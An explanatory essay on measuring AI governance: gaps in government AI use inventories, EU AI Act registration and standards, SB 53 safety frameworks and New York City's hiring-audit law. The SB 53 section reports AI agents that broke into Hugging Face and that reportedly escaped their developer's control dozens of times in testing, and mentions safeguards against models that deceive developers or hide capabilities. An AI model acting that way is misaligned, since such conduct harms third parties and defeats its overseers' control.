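Suppose a city uses one chatbot in its housing, benefits and parking departments. One vendor supplies the language model and another supplies the chat software. The benefits department has also connected an agent tool, which collects a claimant's records and recommends whether to approve the claim. A clerk makes the final decision.

| Counting rule | Total | Entries |
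|---|---|---|
| One per product | 1 | The chatbot, with the agent tool as a feature |
| One per vendor | 2 | The language model and the chat software |
| One per department | 3 | Housing, benefits and parking |
| One per purpose in each department | 4 | Answering questions in three departments, and recommending decisions on claims |
| One per vendor in each department | 6 | Two vendors' products in three departments |
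| High-risk only, if assisting a decision is enough | 1 | The recommendations on claims |
| High-risk only, if AI must be the principal basis | 0 or 1 | The recommendations, if clerks nearly always follow them |

The city could cut its total from six to one by changing the unit it counts, without switching anything off. The choice of unit also changes percentages. If the recommendations on claims are high-risk, the high-risk share of the list is 25% when the city counts purposes and 100% when it counts products.

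Real inventories have the same problem. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) has one entry for a parole tracking system that contains two tools. One recommends how to respond to parole violations, and the other recommends whether to end parole. Both use a risk score that has its own entry in the inventory. The US Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* consists of two spreadsheets, one that lists individual uses and one that estimates the number of licences for common tools, so adding their totals would produce a meaningless number.

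### The federal inventory since 2020

Executive Order 13960 began the federal inventories in 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the fiscal year 2022 inventories. GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) found about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 of 23 large civilian agencies. The other three reported none. Only about 200 of the uses were in operation.

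Fifteen of the 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. The faults included blank fields and duplicates, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023). Two agencies had listed items they later decided were not AI.

In March 2024, OMB then added the categories for effects on rights and safety in memorandum M-24-10. In April 2025, it replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, merging the categories into "high-impact" AI but telling agencies to continue "updating their annual AI use case inventory".

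| Inventory year | Entries |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GAO's count) | About 1,200 |
| 2023 | About 700 |
| 2024 | 1,757 at first, later 2,133 |
| 2025 | 3,611 |

These totals are not comparable from year to year. Agencies probably did not abandon 500 uses between 2022 and 2023. GAO worked from the agencies' own inventories and supporting data, which may have included uses that the public lists left out. FedScoop reports that the 2024 total rose after publication because several agencies missed the deadline. As a result, Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports growth of 105 per cent in 2025, whereas Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the first starts from the earlier, less complete 2024 total.

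NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in the same year, which accounts for more than a quarter of the 1,478 entries that the government added. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to include research and development projects that it had previously left out. The 2024 rules had exempted most research. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also exempts basic and applied research, but not research meant to develop a particular application for the agency's own use.

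Some of the growth in listed systems surely reflects wider use. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that entries for generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Chatbots became much easier to buy in that time, and a change in reporting rules alone could hardly explain a ninefold increase.

OMB has also tried to keep ordinary office software from filling the list. Its 2025 guidance names 20 common commercial uses, such as summarising a long report or generating code, that an agency may report once however many offices have them. High-impact uses still need their own entries. This is a sensible compromise for readers looking for risky systems, but it makes the total a poor measure of how much AI the government uses, because a chatbot used by ten thousand employees can count as one entry, the same as a research project with three users.

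### Complete entries and complete lists

An auditor can check whether each entry has the required information without learning whether the list is missing any systems. GAO's 2023 audit mostly checked the entries, comparing the uses that agencies had reported with OMB's instructions. The Department of Homeland Security, one of the agencies GAO criticised, still had gaps in its inventory in 2024. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that by February 2026 GAO had found the required information in the department's latest inventory. The records still contained little information about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools performed.

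The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small companies, published its first inventory of AI systems in March 2026, two months late. In September its inspector general reported that the inventory omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The inspector general also considered the project high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a process for collecting information about its AI uses.

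Other agencies have used the "principal basis" test to remove uses from the stricter category. In 2025, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB's rules presumed to be high-impact but that the agencies had decided were not. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that eight had gained a high-risk label and 32 had lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

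Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. She thinks it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the process. Her test would give more consistent answers, but it would also cover many tools that have little influence on the decision.

High-impact uses fell from 16.5 per cent of the inventory in 2024 to 12.3 per cent in 2025, even though their number rose from 351 to 445. Part of the fall is due to NASA's entries, only one of which is high-impact. Without them, the 2025 share would be about 13.9 per cent. Brookings also found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on safeguards, so listing a use does not guarantee that anyone can check compliance with the duties attached to it.

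The public inventory leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense. The department had 378 AI uses in February 2026, according to officials quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Civilian agencies can also withhold entries when the law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment.

### California's empty inventory

California's *AB 302* (2023) ordered the state's Department of Technology to make "a comprehensive inventory" of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. The statute gives housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples of areas where such decisions matter. It excludes the courts, the legislature, the University of California and local governments.

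The department contacted 204 state bodies in 2024. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of them replied, a response rate of 97 per cent, and none reported a high-risk system. (Another page of the same document puts the number of replies at 197.)

The employment department replied that it had nothing to report. In the last days of 2020, it had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software from Thomson Reuters gave their claims fraud scores, CalMatters (2025) reports. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, so its answer for 2024 may have been correct. The corrections department also reported nothing, but its answer is much harder to defend, because the law expressly mentions both scores and criminal justice. The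 department was giving most prisoners scores for their risk of reoffending, and one of its tools was COMPAS, a commercial program that critics have accused of racial bias.

Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law for themselves. Even when an agency has a contract for a system, he said, his department does not know whether or how the agency uses it. The department instructs agencies that need help interpreting the law to ask their own lawyers. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing the state's consequential algorithms under a separate bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which suggests that the state has such algorithms.

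The next inventory, published in June 2026, listed six systems in use, one in development and one that the state had abandoned. The six were COMPAS, the Thomson Reuters software, two other corrections tools and two programs that look for cheating by students at California State University. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. The statutory definition had not changed, so the department had given opposite answers about the same tool under the same definition, a clear failure of reliability.

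The Department of Technology attributed the longer list to closer questioning of agencies, but its description of the method mentions interviews only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Of the 175 agencies that returned the survey, ten reported one at some point, and six of those later withdrew their entries. The department asked the ten whether their systems belonged on the list, but it describes no comparable check on the 165 that reported none. Such a procedure is poor at finding missing systems, though it works well for removing ones that don't belong.

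The six agencies withdrew seven systems between them, and most of their reasons look sound. The transport department's traffic tools informed research and did not lead to decisions about individuals. A science museum had switched off the AI features in its cameras. The health information department said its funding portal used no AI or statistical modelling. These reasons appear in the inventory, so outsiders can dispute them.

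KPBS found other tools missing, including Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and a version of ChatGPT that California State University provides under a contract with OpenAI. These may well fall outside the definition, since a general assistant does not necessarily help decide anyone's case. But an employee could use either one to compare job applicants, which would probably bring it within the definition.

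### Registers in the UK and the Netherlands

The UK requires central government bodies to publish records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. In 2023, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies and found that 32 already used AI. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records. That is little more than one for each body using AI in 2023, though the figures are not directly comparable because the survey also covered internal tools that need no record.

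The Dutch algorithm register had hundreds of entries by 2024, many of them from municipalities. That year the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out, and they named 433. Only about 5 per cent of these were in the register, partly because registration was not yet legally required and some of the systems were experiments. The Court relied on the organisations' own answers, so the true number of systems may have been higher.

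A register's length is therefore a poor guide to its coverage. The Dutch register was much longer than the British one but still omitted most of the AI systems that central government reported when an auditor asked. Judging coverage requires a separate estimate of how many systems the register should list.

### Registration under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems in fields such as recruitment, education and public benefits. Providers must register a system before they sell it or put it into service, and public bodies must register their use of it. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, along with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, so nobody can yet compare the entries with actual use.

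Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider decide that a system in one of these fields is not high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. A program that sorts job applications by date might qualify, while one that ranks the applicants would not. The Act as passed in 2024 also requires providers to register the systems they exempt.

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to delete this requirement to reduce the burden on providers. Providers would no longer have had to fill in a fairly short form, though they would still have had to document their reasons and show them to a regulator on request. But a regulator can request documents only for a system it knows about. Because these systems would have disappeared from the database, regulators would have lost their best means of finding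 mistaken exemptions.

Parliament and the member states' governments did not accept the deletion, and the law they adopted, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, keeps the duty to register exempted systems. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does narrow the definition of a "safety component", a status that makes some systems high-risk. Software now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant solely for convenience or efficiency does not count.

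### Agents and unapproved use

Inventories work best for systems that an organisation buys once and uses for a fixed purpose, which AI agents often lack. An employee might set up an agent in March to sort emails, then give it access to benefit claims in May. The use may now be high-risk, even though the product and the contract are the same. An annual inventory taken in April would miss the change.

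Employees can also create new tools faster than anyone can list them. California's Poppy lets state employees build custom AI tools. If staff in each of the 67 departments that gave feedback on its pilot built five, Poppy alone would account for 335. Listing them all would make the few that affect people's rights hard to find, but a single entry for Poppy would not show those few at all. A workable rule might require a new entry whenever a tool gains access to personal records or starts to influence decisions about people.

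Unapproved use leaves even less evidence. When an employee pastes a letter into a free chatbot on a personal phone, the organisation has no contract, no licence and possibly no record. The official who fills in the survey can honestly report that the office uses no AI. Software companies also add AI features to products that an office bought years earlier. OMB's guidance requires agencies to include these features, but agencies can do so only if someone notices the update.

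### Checking a list against other records

Procurement records are a good place to start because they already exist for other purposes. Federal contracting documents list a $300,000 deal between the SBA and the data company Palantir for a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", which appears to be the pilot missing from the inventory. A search for well-known AI vendors would probably have found it. But as Porat pointed out, a contract does not show whether or how an agency uses the product, so each match needs a follow-up question. Procurement records also leave out free tools.

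Network logs cover some of what procurement records miss. They record which outside services an organisation's computers connect to, so a technician can look for visits to chatbot websites or automated requests to an AI company's servers. The logs usually don't show whether an employee used AI to rewrite an email or to assess a claim. They also miss AI use on personal phones and AI features inside approved software, and collecting more detailed logs means monitoring employees more closely.

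A second source can also help estimate how many systems neither source has found. Biologists use this method to count fish. Suppose an agency's inventory has 40 systems and its procurement records reveal 30, of which 20 are already on the inventory. The inventory caught two-thirds of the systems in the procurement records. If it catches the same share of all systems, the total is:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

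The two sources together contain 50 different systems (40 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated 60, so about ten remain unknown. The estimate will be too low if the same systems tend to be missing from both sources, as free chatbots probably are.

Spot audits are slower but can find systems that appear in no record, because the auditor visits an office and asks employees to demonstrate how they work. They are most useful where an agency has reported nothing. If 16 of the 165 Californian agencies that reported no high-risk system actually had one, auditors who visited 20 of the 165 at random would have about an 89 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the 16. They would still have to recognise the system and agree with the agency on what the law means by "high-risk".

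## Leaving the measure to the company being regulated

California's state agencies decided for themselves whether their software belonged on the state's inventory, and at first every agency that replied decided its software did not. Some laws give companies a similar choice. SB 53 lets a large frontier developer write the safety standard it must meet. New York City's law on hiring software lets employers judge whether the law covers the tools they use. Under both laws, the government avoids a measurement it would struggle to make, but the company that makes it has a stake in the result.

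### Frameworks under SB 53

Under SB 53, promises that AI companies used to make voluntarily are now legal obligations. A large developer chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards in its framework. It can change them without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's penalties, so an outside group that thinks a company has broken its framework can do little more than complain.

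OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which predates the Act, has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "High" and "Critical". In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework, and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

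The framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, in case a model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

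The two sides therefore disagreed about how to measure the model's autonomy as well as about what a sentence meant. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, which its internal experts had confirmed. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the autonomy was absent, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI had instead published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

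OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway. It also had no definitive evidence about long-range autonomy, but in that case it assumed that the model fell short. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have had to apply the extra safeguards even on its own reading. SB 53 doesn't specify which way a developer should resolve such doubts.

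The complaint might also discourage caution. If OpenAI had waited for proof before calling the model High, the Midas Project would have had no broken promise to point to.

### The outcome so far

The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint seems to have led to no public finding or penalty by early December 2026.

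The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, as saying that models able to attack a company over a whole weekend clearly had long-range autonomy. The attack makes it much harder for OpenAI to use the same defence for later models, but it doesn't show that Johnston was right in February, because its models were newer and stronger than GPT-5.3-Codex.

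Several experts also thought the July models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Johnston agreed, but admitted the wording left room for dispute. A model can reach the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold.

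A few weeks later OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. So by OpenAI's own classification, the models that broke into Hugging Face had not reached it. Even when nobody disputes a Critical rating, OpenAI keeps a good deal of control, because its pledge to halt ends once OpenAI itself has specified the standards.

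In November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what the Midas Project had said in February. But its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026), compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the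 Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

### "Unclear" whether anyone complies

According to Mission Local, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the legislative hearing on 10 August that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

The state has not directly answered her. When Mission Local asked about criticism of SB 53, a spokeswoman for Governor Newsom replied that the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Office of Emergency Services commented only on which incidents developers must report. Neither said whether any company was following its own framework.

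The state may not know whether a developer has followed its framework. Anyone can check whether the framework has been published, but an inspector would need the company's internal records to find out whether it ran the tests it promised and stopped when the results meant it should. SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor to examine those records.

### Risk tiers in the European Code

The EU's Code of Practice also lets providers set their own thresholds, which it calls systemic risk tiers. A provider that has signed the Code must define measurable tiers for each risk it identifies, based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for weak tests and other uncertainties.

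These conditions rule out purely verbal thresholds, but two providers can still choose very different numbers. If one company starts a tier at solving 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and another starts it at 80 per cent, a model that solves 60 per cent would need the tier's safeguards only at the first company. Both tiers are measurable, and each company could probably write a plausible justification for its threshold.

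The main difference from California is what the regulator can do next. Signatories must give the AI Office their full frameworks, without redactions, and a report on each model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these providers:

- It can demand documents and information under Article 91, as it has done with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
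- Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
- It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these articles mentions risk tiers or lets the Commission replace a provider's number with its own. If the Commission thought 80 per cent was too high, it would have to argue that the provider had failed in its duty under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission could get evidence for that argument by running its own test, while California's Attorney General would have to get such evidence through an investigation or a lawsuit.

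However, the public usually learns less in Europe, because providers only have to publish summaries, and sometimes not even those. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because the framework was public.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 gives companies a different kind of discretion. Since July 2023, it has applied to "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use such a tool in the city only if the tool gets an independent bias audit every year, and the employer posts a summary of the audit online and gives the required notices.

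The law specifies the measurement fairly clearly. For each sex and racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. As a rule of thumb, US employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that the employer may be discriminating. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it posts the figure.

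Employers have much more freedom to decide whether their software counts as such a tool. Under the city's rules, it counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent, and an interview and work experience 30 per cent each. The law covers that software, but would stop covering it if the employer weighted all three equally, even though the software would be the same and may be just as biased. An outsider can't see the weights, and the employer may never have written them down.

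### What a missing audit can mean

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports tested which audit reports and notices a job applicant could find. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

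The researchers warn against concluding that the 373 employers with no posted audit broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit and be hiding it, or have posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Only some of these are violations, and the public cannot tell whether a company is complying. The researchers call this "null compliance".

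The missing figure is the number of employers that the law covers. The 18 audits that the students found would mean 90 per cent compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but only 9 per cent if it covered 200. Both rates assume that the law covered all 18 employers that posted audits, and some may have posted audits that they didn't owe. One published its audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

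The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. These replies could reflect widespread avoidance of the law, or a law that covers few tools. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than others. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. These limits affect the estimate of how many employers comply visibly, but not the main finding, because a larger sample would still leave the number of covered employers unknown.

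The posted audits are also hard to interpret. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with good results may be more willing to publish them. An employer with a poor result has a reason to withhold it, since the audit could become evidence in a discrimination case. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

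### Two readings of the same audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. One bad audit could account for several of these, and nobody has fully investigated them. Even so, the gap is large for two public bodies reading the same documents. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

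Neither body's count provides much information about employers that post nothing. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers already known to have published audits.

The city relied mostly on complaints to find the rest. But rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, and 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its approach would probably have missed it.

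The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of posted audits. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it.

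The department has since become more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with an "enforcement-oriented approach". More inspectors would help enforce this law mainly if they visited employers that have posted nothing and asked to see how those employers use their software.

### How companies use their discretion

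A company that interprets its own duty tends to choose a reading that requires less of it. OpenAI read its framework as requiring two conditions where the Midas Project saw one. In New York, the journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that employers avoid the law by saying that a human takes part in hiring (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Some may be wrong, because the law can cover a tool even when a person makes the final decision. Such readings are not necessarily dishonest. A lawyer whose client faces an unclear rule will usually recommend the least demanding defensible interpretation, and nobody in authority has told these companies that their readings are wrong.

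Companies can also lower the standard itself, which SB 53 openly allows. A company that finds its threshold inconvenient may prefer to write a new framework rather than rely on a disputed reading of the old one. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after its agents' breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A rewrite can make rules stricter or looser, and it would be wrong to assume that this one loosens them. Either way, the Act requires only a published justification.

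Competitors influence the standard too. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must meet conditions such as announcing the change and keeping its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If several developers had such a clause, one careless release could still lead all of them to loosen their rules. The EU's Code has a milder version of this problem because it defines best practice by what the leading providers accept.

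Some employers in New York copied more directly, posting the same audit report as others that used the same vendor. The students found 18 reports, but only 13 were distinct. The city lets employers pool their data for an audit, but each must publish its own report. A shared report shows how the tool performed across the vendor's customers, but one employer's applicants may fare much worse than the average.

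A regulator could correct all of this if it could make the measurement itself. But New York City's department did not know who used hiring tools, and California has no test of its own for long-range autonomy.

### Trust but verify

The best defence of SB 53's approach is that the government could not have written good thresholds itself. Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify". Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to publish the evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. A fixed threshold from 2025 might already be out of date, while a company can revise its own within weeks. Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken jobs that give reason to read this defence carefully, though they don't make it wrong. One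 writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports the claim about evidence. Before SB 53, no law required OpenAI to follow its own framework. Now a small group can compare a public promise with a public safety report and accuse the company of a specific violation, and the company has to explain itself. The public learned from the exchange that OpenAI has no definitive test for a capability on which its safeguards depend. A legislator could respond, for example, by requiring developers to assume that a capability is present when they cannot measure it.

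The same case gives less support to the claim about expertise. OpenAI surely knew more about its model than any official did, but it could not measure long-range autonomy reliably either. Its experts had to make a judgement, and their employer had an interest in the answer.

Local Law 144 produced much less evidence because employers decide whether it covers them. SB 53 clearly applies to OpenAI, so a missing framework would be a violation, but a missing audit in New York could mean either that an employer broke the law or that it decided the law didn't cover it. Trusting a company to choose its standard is therefore less risky than trusting it to decide whether it has a duty. New York City could have learned more, while leaving employers most of their freedom, by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement saying whether the law covers it and why.

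Where audits were published online, the Comptroller's staff could use them to find the 17 potential problems that the city had missed. A similar check under SB 53 would be harder because a published framework contains a company's promises, while the evidence that it kept them is mostly internal. California's Attorney General has tried to get such evidence from OpenAI by subpoena. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents, and mostly sent material that was already public. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

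## Putting the measurement before the duty

Legislators who lack a measurement can schedule a law so that a way to measure exists before the duty that needs it takes effect, rather than leave the measurement to the companies they regulate. The EU planned its rules for high-risk AI systems this way, but the standards came late, and in 2026 it had to postpone the rules.

### What the EU's standards are for

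The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, require an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act leaves most of the detail, including how to test for these qualities, to harmonised standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these technical documents at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's request, these can include anything in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Providers may demonstrate compliance in another way, but they then lose the presumption and have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

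A standard passes through several stages before it has this effect. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes a draft, and national members comment and vote on it in an "enquiry". A second, formal vote normally follows, and then publication. The European Commission next checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains. The presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

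The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's publication, and originally set a deadline of April 2025. That would have given companies about 16 months to apply them before the duties began on 2 August 2026. But CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and a timetable from the Council of the European Union gives a new one of August 2026, the same month the duties were due to begin. (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2025, which is probably a mistake, because the Commission revised its request only that June.) Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

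The Act rightly scheduled the standards before the duties, but it did not make the duties' start date depend on the standards being finished. When the standards were delayed by a year or more, the start date did not change.

### Where the standards stand

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a shortcut, which they called exceptional and temporary. If members approve a draft at the enquiry, the organisations skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves time, but if an expert points out during the enquiry that a test measures the wrong thing, the organisations may still publish the first version with that fault.

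The first standard appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, the procedures a provider uses to organise and check its own work. It therefore doesn't set out how to measure an AI system's accuracy or robustness. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, 94 days after its adoption, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

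Catalogue entries show that some of the standards are still unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) covers cybersecurity, its *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers logging (the records a system keeps of its own operation), and its *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft on managing risks.

| Standard | Latest known stage | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, 14 October 2026 | Published July 2026 |
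| Cybersecurity | Submitted to enquiry, 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| Logging | Submitted to enquiry, 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
| Risk management | Submitted to enquiry, May 2026 | No date in the draft |

The logging draft reached the enquiry more than 15 months after its due date, so the forecast dates may slip again. Even if they don't, the Commission still has to review each standard. If the review again takes 94 days, the Commission will cite the logging standard on about 1 September 2027.

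The public knows fairly little about how these standards are developed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about the process (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Faster procedures make her request more important, because they give outsiders fewer chances to object before a standard gains legal effect.

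European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, although providers' duties had applied for more than a year. Instead, the Commission points providers to the Code of Practice, which does not give them a presumption of compliance.

### The conditional start that the EU rejected

In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its draft Digital Omnibus on AI, that the high-risk rules apply only after it had adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Providers would then have six or twelve months to prepare, depending on the type of system. If no decision came in time, the rules would apply anyway on a fixed date.

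| | Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act as passed in 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after its decision, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 12 months after its decision, and no later than 2 August 2028 |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

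The European Commission justified the delay by citing the missing standards and member states' lateness in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would assess products. It said that starting on time would have raised costs for companies and public authorities and slowed innovation. It also wanted a latest possible start date, because it thought the flexibility should be temporary.

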